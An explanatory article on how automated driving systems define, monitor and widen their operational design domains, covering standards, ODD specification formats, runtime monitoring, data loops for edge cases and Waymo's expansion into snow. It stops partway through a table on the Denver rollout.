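# Extending the operational design domain of automated driving systems: finding edge cases and training on hard samples

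## Background: operating conditions, levels of automation and the development loop

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human watching the road, for as long as it is switched on. Every ADS now on public roads works only under stated conditions, such as particular streets, a maximum speed and certain weather. Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. Developers usually begin with a narrow ODD and widen it in rounds. In each round, they collect situations that the system handles badly, add them to its training data, retrain it, test it and release it again. The title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates the scale. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

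Much of the work goes into edge cases, which are uncommon situations inside or at the border of the ODD that the system may handle badly. But developers can only collect edge cases that a person or program has already found.

### Levels of automation

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite by its number, J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that writes technical standards. Its six levels record how a human and a machine divide the work of driving. (Choosing the destination does not count as driving in this sense.)

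| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot go on | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | None |
| 1 | Shared | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the human is still the driver and must supervise throughout.

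A system's level of automation does not measure its skill. Airport shuttles on fixed, fenced courses have been Level 4 for decades because little can get in their way, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The level also depends on what the maker intends, so a robotaxi built for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel. Knowing what a system can do therefore requires both its level and its ODD.

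Some carmakers are currently pulling back from Level 3. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that BMW does not offer it in the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes is also leaving Level 3 for now, while Level 4 robotaxis advance.

### What an ODD contains

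SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent, such as lane markings.

A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) might cover the streets of one city, at up to 45 mph, by day and by night, in light rain but not in snow. All of these conditions have to hold at once. The car is inside its ODD on a 35 mph street at two in the morning in drizzle, but snow on the same street would put it outside, however slowly it drove.

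Real permits look much like this. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), a table from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, showed that in March 2025 the robotaxi maker Zoox could test without a safety driver in part of San Francisco's South of Market district, at all hours, at up to 45 mph, in clear conditions, light rain and fog. Mercedes had a permit for its Level 3 system on certain highways, in daytime, at up to 40 mph, with heavy fog, snowstorms and flooded roads excluded. Waymo's entry covered all times of day and night, all speeds, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". These entries show the conditions in which a company may drive, but not how well its system copes with them.

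The manufacturer sets the limits of its vehicles' operational design domain (ODD). To get a deployment permit in California, it must identify the ODD, and the rule text that California DMV (2025) proposed would also require it to certify that the vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside it. Technology is only one reason for choosing particular limits; SAE International also mentions revenue and risk management. Standards bodies have worked on taxonomies and formal languages for describing ODDs, since "light rain" can mean different things to different engineers.

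### At the border

When conditions change during a trip and no longer fit the ODD, engineers call this an ODD exit, but a brief lapse does not have to count as one. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map and following the car ahead, but when they later fade for longer, it asks the human to take over.

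A Level 3 system alerts the person in the driver's seat with a request to intervene. That person does not have to watch the road beforehand but must stay awake and able to respond. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. If the person does not respond, a separate function in some vehicles brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

A Level 4 system cannot count on anyone taking over, so it has to bring the car to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition. Depending on the circumstances, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to its depot. When the drizzle in the example turns to snow, the robotaxi stops in a safe place.

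A Level 4 car can also get stuck inside its ODD, and a remote assistant may then help. In another of the standard's examples, the car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The assistant supplies information while the ADS still does the driving. Waymo had such an arrangement from the start of its driverless testing in California. When Waymo received the state's first permit for tests without a safety driver, Automotive Fleet reported that a car that could not interpret a situation would stop and contact the company's support staff.

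All of this depends on the ADS detecting that something is wrong. Snow is fairly easy to detect. It is harder to detect that the software has mistaken a pedestrian for a signpost, because the street, speed, hour and weather are all within limits and the software reports no problem. The vehicle has not left its ODD, so the ADS does not begin a safe stop. The ODD boundary therefore gives much less protection against surprises inside the ODD than against conditions outside it.

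### What "the model" is

The classic design splits the driving software into three parts. Perception turns the raw signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car. In its early years Waymo had a separate model for each small job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, and it has since merged them into a few large models.

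The alternative is a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes Tesla's strategy this way. Waymo objects that engineers can hardly reconstruct why such a network made a given decision, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's warning about competitors' growing reliance on it. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and the two designs are closer than the dispute suggests. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training adjusts the company's whole chain of networks together, as it would an end-to-end system. Unlike a single network, the chain also produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, and a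 separate validation layer checks every planned path before the car follows it.

"The model" can mean any of these trained networks, from a pedestrian detector to an end-to-end driver. The next few paragraphs apply to all of them.

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them using a training set, a collection of examples in which each input comes with the right answer, called its label. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. A simple one for driving would have two classes, "brake" and "do not brake".

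For each example the classifier gives a probability to each class. The loss measures how wrong it was. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if *p* is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training changes the parameters θ in small steps so as to lower the average loss over all *N* examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\ln p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

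Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th input and *y<sub>i</sub>* its label. The average matters a good deal for edge cases. Suppose that ten examples in a million show some odd situation, and that the model gets each of them badly wrong, with a loss of 2.3. Together they add 0.000023 to *L*, and training has almost no reason to correct them. (An example can be rare without being hard, and the other way round.)

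The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the model switches from one answer to another. It can be drawn when there are only two inputs, such as the distance *d* to an obstacle in metres and the speed *v* at which the car approaches it in metres per second. A classifier that brakes whenever contact is less than three seconds away has the line *d* = 3*v* as its boundary, so at 10 m/s it switches at 30 metres. With the millions of inputs in a camera image, nobody can draw the boundary. Training examples fix its position fairly well in regions where there are many of them, but where there are few, its position depends largely on how the training happened to go.

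A flexible model can also fit its boundary to individual training examples, including their chance details and labelling errors. The training loss is then very low, but the model makes errors on new examples. This is called overfitting, and the standard check for it is a held-out test set, which developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test measures little more than memorization. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe) proposes describing the ODD as a set of scenarios, assigning the recorded examples to them, and dividing the data for training and testing based on those scenarios. A scenario is a stretch of driving described by its road, conditions, actors and their actions over time.

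Even with a clean test set, a test score predicts performance only in conditions like those tested. If a company trains a model on dry streets in Phoenix and deploys it in San Francisco fog, the inputs come from a different distribution, and the old test score no longer predicts performance well. This is called distribution shift. ODD extension, which means adding new conditions to the ODD after development and validation for them, causes this shift deliberately.

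### One turn of the data loop

Suppose the robotaxi from the example brakes late one evening for a man carrying a sheet of plywood across the street. The board hides most of his body. Nobody gets hurt, and the car records the encounter.

Someone or something has to notice the event among millions of uneventful miles. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to search driving logs and flag poor driving, and riders and local communities also report problems. Tesla relies on its customers' cars. According to Ullrich and colleagues, new software first runs in "shadow mode", making predictions without influencing the car. More than 200 automatic triggers detect discrepancies, such as in another vehicle's estimated position or speed, and mark the data as worth collecting.

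Engineers then have to find the cause, which may lie in the design of the system or in a gap in its data. If the training set has hardly any examples of people behind large flat objects, adding one clip will not change much, so the developer automatically searches the stored recordings for similar ones, which is called mining. The new clips need labels, and at this scale software writes most of them. Waymo also generates a better version of the car's behaviour, which in this case would be braking earlier, and trains on that.

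Developers then test the retrained version, which must handle the plywood and everything the old version handled. A case that the old version handled but the new one fails is a regression. Tesla guards against regressions with a growing set of unit tests, fixed checks that each new network must pass. Waymo replays the problem in simulation, has the Critic verify the fix, and releases the new version only once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Tesla returns its retrained network to shadow mode before letting it control a car. Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla has published no safety argument for the step from shadow mode to actual control.

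These are the companies' own procedures, described largely in their own words. Neither Waymo post gives a figure for how often a fix also works in new situations of the same kind, such as a man carrying a mattress.

Before car makers adopted development loops, they followed the classical V-model, in which engineers write down the requirements, build the system, and test each part against its requirement. This approach requires a complete list of requirements, which nobody can write for open traffic. Describing a street scene by only ten features with five possible values each already gives 9,765,625 combinations, without counting any movement. Streets also change, so a list that was complete last year would be incomplete now. Ullrich and colleagues call the situations missing from every list "unknown unknowns", and they extend the V-model into a cycle in which monitoring on the road leads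 to a revised ODD and new data. Waymo concedes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible and looks for more of them in simulation.

Safety standards have moved partway in the same direction. The older one, ISO 26262, follows the V-model. ISO 21448 covers cases like the one in the example, where every part worked as built and the plywood was enough to cause the late braking. Engineers call a scenario feature like the plywood a triggering condition, and the standard prescribes a repeated search for such conditions. Rabe points out that ISO 21448 still lacks explicit rules for managing training datasets.

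## How the operating conditions are written down and checked while driving

Software can check for a condition such as "light rain" only if the condition is defined numerically. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), published by the British standards body BSI as PAS 1883, provided many of the numbers needed. Much of its content went into the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025, and its *Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

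### The taxonomy

Each document contains a taxonomy, a tree of conditions that runs from general to specific. Both trees have the same three main branches.

| Branch | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Road type and surface, lane width, junctions, tunnels, school zones, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Rainfall, fog, position of the sun, satellite positioning |
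| Dynamic elements | Traffic and the vehicle itself | Traffic density, types of road user, ambulances, the car's own speed |

A traffic light counts as scenery because it stays in place, even though its colour changes. Developers may stop at any level of the tree, but they then commit to everything under the entry they choose. A company that lists only "roundabouts", for example, is committing to cars that can handle mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts too.

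Khastgir suggests classing rain as light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.6, heavy from 7.6 to 50, violent from 50 to 100, and a cloudburst above 100. Snow is light when visibility is more than a kilometre and heavy when it is less than half a kilometre. Day means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night less than 1 lux.

Other engineers set different thresholds. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines limits for an automated parking system, and its "sunlight" class begins at about 108 lux. A scene at 500 lux is sunlight by that table but too dark to be day by Khastgir's. Two companies could therefore use the same words in an ODD and mean different conditions.

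A rainfall limit also needs to specify the period and area over which the rain is averaged. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so a one-minute average from a gauge differs from the average over a weather-radar pixel, and the rain falling on the car may be much heavier than either. The new guide will help, since BSI lists detailed examples of describing wind and rain in space and time in the guide's scope.

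### Writing the rules

The written sample definitions in PAS 1883 consist of statements containing either "we allow" or "we do not allow". *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* calls these permissive and restrictive constraints. Some limits depend on other attributes. For example, a car might be allowed 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain, and a checklist with one row per attribute cannot express this rule.

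Translation between formats can lose information as well. One of PAS 1883's examples comes from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist for the trial permits snow on the ground in "small depths only", while the written version of the same ODD simply allows snow. (Neither version says how deep "small" is.)

Here is what an ODD could look like for the robotaxi from the previous section, with invented limits:

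```
INCLUDE, all of:
  zone             mapped streets of one city
  road type        distributor roads, minor roads
  speed            at most 45 mph
  rainfall         below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute
  fog visibility   at least 200 m
  light            day, low light, night with street lighting
  road users       vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals
EXCLUDE, any of:
  snowfall         any
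  road surface     icy, flooded, snow-covered
CONDITION:
  on a wet road    speed at most 35 mph
```

If the road is still wet half an hour after a shower, a car travelling at 40 mph is outside the ODD, even though the rain limit no longer matters. The car can return to the ODD by slowing down.

How a developer treats conditions missing from the specification can matter more than any single number in it. If the specification omits hail and the developer allows anything unlisted, the car may drive through a hailstorm. If the developer instead forbids anything unlisted, the car has to stop for hail and for every harmless condition the developer forgot to list.

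Computers can read rules in roughly this form. OpenODD, a format that the standards association ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, stores an ODD as structured text or as a spreadsheet, with rules for including and excluding conditions. It can also describe the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the car at a given moment. To compare the two, the tool in *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates both descriptions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

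One example is a parking assistant whose ODD requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve, and excludes puddles or snow if the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the lane. If the current space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, the solver finds a contradiction, so the car is outside its ODD. If the same space were away from the shoulder and the lane, the car would be inside its ODD despite the snow. An engineer reading the rule quickly might well miss that it excludes snow only in combination with those locations.

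The tool can also check an ODD on its own, to see whether any situation could satisfy it. Rule sets can contain errors, especially when software writes them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined their parking limits by fitting a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no splits, to simulated drives. One of the resulting rules puts a car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h. Another puts it inside above about 57 km/h, provided that the rain is not too heavy. A car doing 60 km/h in moderate rain can satisfy both. Branches of a decision tree cannot overlap, so the published version of the first rule probably omits an upper limit. Even with that limit restored, the car would be outside its ODD at 50 km/h and inside it at 60, which an engineer would be unlikely to write by hand.

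### The written domain and the training data

The previous section's ten attributes, with five values each, form a grid of 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost ten million, cells. Adding a sixth value, such as light snow, to one attribute enlarges the grid by a fifth, or 5<sup>9</sup> = 1,953,125 cells, because the new value can occur with every combination of the other nine attributes.

The simplest measure of coverage in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is whether each cell of such a grid contains any data. A million recorded scenes would leave about 90% of the original grid empty, even if no two fell into the same cell. But there are only 45 pairs of attributes, each with 25 combinations of values, so a dataset can contain all 1,125 of these combinations while most of the grid stays empty. A claim of "full coverage" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether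 it refers to cells or to pairs of values.

Not every cell needs its own data, because some are physically impossible and a model that has learned to recognise cyclists in rain and cyclists at dusk will often recognise them in rain at dusk. Developers constantly rely on this generalisation, but the ODD does not show where it fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the result as a mismatch between the ODD and the model's approximation of it, where the model does not adequately cover parts of the ODD.

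In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one developer said that classifying camera data by the ODD's categories shows what is missing and guides further collection. Another said that some of the required data is very hard to get, such as images of animals, because somebody has to find the few frames that contain them before anyone can label them.

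More data would not close the gap entirely, because people write the ODD in terms of weather, roads and traffic, while the model receives pixels or laser points. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of an ageing sensor, whose output changes although the written conditions stay the same. Mounting a camera elsewhere can have a similar effect. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) warns that models trained on passenger-car recordings may transfer poorly to other viewpoints. It also includes the sensor configuration in a dataset's description, because the configuration determines which parts of the surroundings the vehicle can perceive. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers mostly use machine learning where nobody can fully specify the operating domain. The more basic difficulty is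 therefore that they need an ODD for components whose domain they usually cannot fully specify.

### Deriving the conditions from data

If experts cannot write the full list, perhaps recorded operation can supply it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, worked out a way of doing this at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded condition is a point *x<sub>i</sub>* whose coordinates are measured quantities, such as speed and altitude. Around each point the method places a smooth bump with height 1 at the centre:

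$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix Σ<sub>*i*</sub> sets the width of the bump. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps and isolated points get narrow ones, so a single stray recording does not add much territory. The bumps then combine into one score:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose only two recorded points are close enough to matter, and their bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at a new condition. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold set using held-out recordings. With a budget of 10%, at most about one in ten future conditions like those recorded should fall below the threshold. If engineers also supply conditions they know are outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those conditions score close to zero.

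Christensen and colleagues' main test used data for two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 recorded points) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925). The true ODD of each version was known, so they could compare the derived ODD with it at a million test points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true ODD, whereas accepting every point would have given 79% in the vertical case and 74% in the horizontal case. However, at the calibrated threshold, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the true ODD in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal case.

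That is consistent with a budget of 10% because the budget applies to conditions like those in the recordings, and many of the test points lay in valid regions that the recordings never covered. The method is conservative. It also did far better than simply drawing the tightest convex shape around all the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the test points there, while their method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% once it had the region's points as counterexamples.

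These figures don't show how well the method would work for driving. Collision avoidance has a few numerical inputs, while a street scene has many inputs, some of them not numerical. In a synthetic test with only five dimensions and sparse data, the derived region depended heavily on the width of the bumps. At a fixed threshold, its overlap with the true region (the shared volume divided by the combined volume) was at most 3% with the default width rule and up to 59% with narrower bumps.

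Christensen and colleagues themselves raise the more serious objection that the method finds the conditions in which a system has often operated, which are not necessarily the conditions in which it is safe. If a fleet often drives into low sun and handles it badly, the derived ODD will include low sun unless somebody labels it as a counterexample. It will also leave out rare conditions that the cars handle well. This is awkward for edge cases, which by definition appear in few recordings. An engineer can use such a method to find conditions for which there is little evidence, but somebody still has to decide what the system should be able to do in them.

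### Checking the conditions on the road

PAS 1883 requires an ADS to monitor its ODD attributes as it drives. But the requirements for that monitoring are outside the scope of both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, so a developer can use them to decide which attributes to check but not how accurate the checks must be.

Some attributes are easy to check while driving. The car measures its own speed, gets its position from satellites and its map, and reads road type, tunnels and school zones from the same map. A cheap sensor measures light. Fog is harder to check because visibility in metres describes how far people can see. Khastgir notes that this measure applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, so a camera and a lidar may stop detecting the same pedestrian at different distances.

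Weather services and roadside sensors can send the car values it cannot measure itself. This works only if the data is accurate and arrives in time, and a regional rainfall figure may be wrong for a particular street. Maps also go out of date when roadworks begin.

A plain yes or no also discards information, since a car just inside several limits at once may be in more danger than a car slightly beyond one of them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore feed live conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 in dry daylight but one in 50 in rain at dusk, and that sensor readings imply a 70% chance of rain at dusk and a 30% chance of dry daylight. The expected miss rate is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001,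 or about 1.4%, and the car can slow down accordingly. The accuracy of such a confidence score depends on the probabilities in the tables, which experts supply at first in the proof of concept and data can refine later.

*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, takes the probabilities from testing instead. Sun first specifies and extracts the ODD in quantitative terms, then trains vision models to be robust to unseen natural variations, collecting edge cases along the way. Tests during development show how likely the system is to fail in each known environment. On the road, a Bayesian model combines these failure rates with the current conditions to give more accurate warnings. Each round of testing can therefore also improve the monitor, which connects monitoring to the data loop. However,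 the failure rates come from known environments, so they provide little information about new kinds of failure.

Out-of-distribution detectors compare the input with the training data rather than with the written conditions. A simple version stores the features that a network computed for its training images and raises an alarm when a new image's features are far from all of them. It might well raise an alarm for the man behind the sheet of plywood, whom no weather or speed limit covers. But it cannot replace a check of the ODD, because a car doing 50 mph on a familiar street has broken its 45 mph limit even though every image looks normal. Models also make mistakes on inputs that closely resemble their training data, so a familiar image does not guarantee a correct answer.

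### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

A full taxonomy has hundreds of entries, and training a separate detector for each would take enormous effort. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could in principle recognise any entry from its description. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), some of them at Volkswagen, tested this zero-shot, meaning without any training for the task. They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 ODD elements, which covered road markings, signs, scenery, weather, and conditions such as a sign that is hard to read. Each image had one correct label, and they measured recall, the share of images the model labelled correctly.

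Recall depended heavily on how the prompt was written. With a flat list of all the labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a recall of 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts", one each for markings, signs, scenery, weather and trigger conditions, raised this to 0.59, and having each expert reason step by step raised it to 0.73. The step-by-step version used more than 24,000 tokens of prompt text per image, against about 1,400 for the flat list, which is a lot for a system that must respond quickly while driving. Having the model re-check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36. Having it first identify the type of road lowered recall to 0.22, probably because an error at the first step ruled out the right answer at the next.

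The group then compared four models using the best prompt:

| Model | Recall, all 232 elements | Recall, weather only | Precision, Mapillary | Recall, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The last two columns come from Mapillary Vistas, an existing set of street images on which the models also had to locate each object. Precision is the share of reported objects that were present. Recall was much higher on these images because the categories are fewer, broader and more common, such as buildings and standard signs. A developer looking only at the Mapillary figures would greatly overestimate how well these models recognise a damaged lane marking.

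Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a stand-alone sensor in the car, but useful for offline work such as auditing a route in advance. That seems right, although the figure could understate or overstate how well such models would do on the road. Choosing among 232 labels is harder than answering a single question such as whether it is snowing, and newer models would probably do better than these four, which date from 2025 or earlier. But people had picked the images to show each element clearly, and most of them showed daytime scenes. Checking consecutive frames helps less than it would if errors were independent, because whatever made the first frame difficult is usually still there in the third. With independent errors, a model that misses 27% of cases would miss the same element three times in a row only 2% of the time.

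False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that reports snow on a clear day makes the car stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic. The main test could not measure false alarms because each image had only one label, and the models may have correctly named other things in it.

### Where the check breaks down

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers driverless trucks that run between depots and must not drive in heavy snowfall. When heavy snow falls, the truck has to measure it correctly, conclude that it has left its ODD, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop. The general template for the safety argument lacked this last step, which was added only when the template was applied to trucks. If the truck fails to recognise heavy snowfall, it keeps driving in weather it was not designed for. The paper proposes tracking how often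 the fleet misses heavy snow, and narrowing the ODD or changing the sensors if the rate is too high. To calculate that rate, the operator needs a separate record of when it snowed.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) treats unnoticed operation outside the ODD as a separate state. If something else goes wrong in that state, whether the vehicle can still stop safely may depend on luck. Sharp limits can also cause problems, because a vehicle may cross in and out of its ODD repeatedly when, for example, humidity hovers around a limit of 90%. Control engineers usually deal with this by setting two thresholds. The robotaxi might leave its ODD when rainfall reaches 2.5 mm per hour and return only once the rate drops below 2 mm per hour.

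Cars have hardly any way to measure some attributes. PAS 1883 lists ice, oil, mud and leaves on the road surface, but a car may detect a thin film of oil only when its tyres slip. The standard defines snowfall by what a human observer can see, and a driverless car has no such observer. Flooding, which later led to a Waymo recall, is hard to judge because a camera records the surface of the water but not its depth.

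Some hazards can arise while the vehicle is within every stated limit, and better sensors would not help with them. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where the vehicle drives, and it distinguishes the ODD from a scenario, which also describes what other road users do. The example specification allows pedestrians, but it has no line for a pedestrian who walks backwards while filming a friend, or for one hidden behind a sheet of plywood. Adding a line for every such case would make the list endless, and the car would need a detector for each line.

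## How a developer widens the domain, and narrows it again

Since nobody can list every hazard in advance, developers usually widen an ODD a few conditions at a time. They test each new condition first in simulation or on a test track, where a mistake does the least harm, then on public roads with a human ready to take over, and only later with nobody at the wheel. Narrowing an ODD can be much faster. In April 2026, Waymo narrowed its ODD within a day, after one of its cars drove into floodwater.

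### What a new condition changes

The example robotaxi's ODD excludes all snowfall and any snow-covered road. If its developer wants to add light snow, changing the snowfall line alone would achieve little. The car would still leave its ODD as soon as snow covered the street, and would have to wait until someone cleared it. The developer also has to change the road-surface line and the speed limit.

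The speed limit matters because of grip. If a car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, its braking distance is

$$s=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *v* is its speed, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, typically about 0.7 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow. At 35 mph the car needs about 18 metres on the dry road and 62 metres on the snow. To stop within 18 metres on snow, it would have to drive at about 19 mph. A planner tuned on dry streets would therefore follow other cars too closely in snow, even if it recognised everything around it perfectly.

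Engineers compare the old domain with the new one in this way for each part of the system, and list what could go wrong. For light snow, the list might begin like this:

| Part | What snow changes | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Flakes reflect laser light; slush covers cameras; lane lines disappear | The car brakes for nothing or misses a pedestrian |
| Prediction | People walk in the road where nobody has cleared the pavement | The car expects them to step back onto the pavement |
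| Planning | Braking takes longer; snowbanks narrow the street | The car brakes too late |
| Safe stop | Ploughed snow fills the shoulder | The car has nowhere to pull over |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the snow gets heavier than the new ODD allows, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition while still driving in that snow, so the developer must test the safe stop in somewhat worse weather than the ODD permits.

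### From the test track to the public

Next, the developer records drives in snow. The system may not yet drive in these conditions by itself, so either human drivers collect the first data or the system drives with a specialist in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The developer then retrains the models on the new data and checks that they still work on dry streets.

On a closed course, engineers can make a car skid on ice twenty times without endangering anyone. But the car meets only the situations they thought to set up. Simulation can test far more variations, provided the simulated snow affects the simulated sensors and tyres as real snow would.

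Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations missing from the engineers' test scenarios. The safety operator prevents many crashes there, but after each intervention developers can't see what the car would have done next. They can replay the moment in simulation to estimate it, but the result again depends on the quality of the simulation.

Driverless trips with staff remove that protection while keeping the number of trips small. They also test situations that an operator would otherwise handle, such as a door left open or a police officer who wants the car to move. Opening the service to the public then adds many more trips, which bring rarer situations. How many trips a developer needs before each step is a difficult statistical question.

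### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo's cars could already drive in rain, fog and freezing temperatures when the company began preparing them for snow. The Denver Gazette (2025) quotes a July 2025 statement that Waymo had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow or with snow on the ground. In October, Waymo set out its plan in a blog post, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025).

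The plan treats snow as a range of conditions. Snow in the air ranges from a light dusting to a whiteout. The road surface may be covered in snow or have patches of ice, and snow may pile up along the roadside. In its pictures, Waymo further sorts winter streets into those that are icy, well ploughed, marked by tyre tracks, lightly dusted, slushy or under falling snow. These distinctions are useful because the conditions can occur separately. On a clear morning after a storm, the cameras may have a perfect view while the junctions are covered in ice. But the post gives no numerical limits, so an outsider cannot tell where a light dusting ends.

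To collect data, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. That equals at most 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles the company cites as experience behind its newest system, though the comparison is rough because the two figures count different kinds of driving. According to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent.

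Subdividing makes the shortage worse. If a company had 50,000 snowy miles spread evenly over six types of winter street, it would have about 8,300 miles of each, and perhaps no recording of a pedestrian slipping in front of the car. Waymo augments its scarce snow data with AI methods, but this helps only to the extent that the artificial examples resemble real ones.

Waymo used new hardware as well as new data. The fifth generation of its system can handle cold weather and light snow, while the company designed the sixth for severe winters. Snow and slush can stick to sensor housings and block the sensors, as Westword notes, so the new cars have an automatic cleaning system with heating elements. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. Each car also shares weather data with the rest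 of the fleet in its city.

Waymo validates all this through real driving, closed courses and simulation. On the closed courses, engineers make the car lose traction on ice. In simulation, they can run winter scenes all year, including events too rare to wait for, such as New Orleans's exceptional snowfall the previous winter. The company then expands service with guidelines on when its cars will operate in local conditions. The post gives no test results or pass marks, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

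During the winter of 2025–26, the cars encountered heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, according to Westword. In February, Waymo (2026) described this as validating the sixth-generation system across some of the country's snowiest cities. PhillyVoice reports that in Philadelphia the company started with human drivers in the summer of 2025 and moved to autonomous driving with a human at the wheel in December. One of its aims was to learn how closures, road maintenance and public transport change in each city when it snows.

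Denver, where Waymo planned to open next, had a warm, dry winter. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* reports that the company told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would let the whole fleet handle harsher conditions. This is plausible for grip on ice, because ice in Detroit is much like ice in Denver. It is less convincing for ploughing and road closures, which Waymo itself says differ from city to city.

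### Where winter service stands

Denver went through the usual stages in about a year:

| Time | Stage in Denver | Season |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | Mapping and testing on city streets | Autumn |
| Winter 2025–26 | Tests with humans in the driver's seat | A warm, dry winter |
| July and August 2026 | Driverless cars, with employees as riders | Summer |
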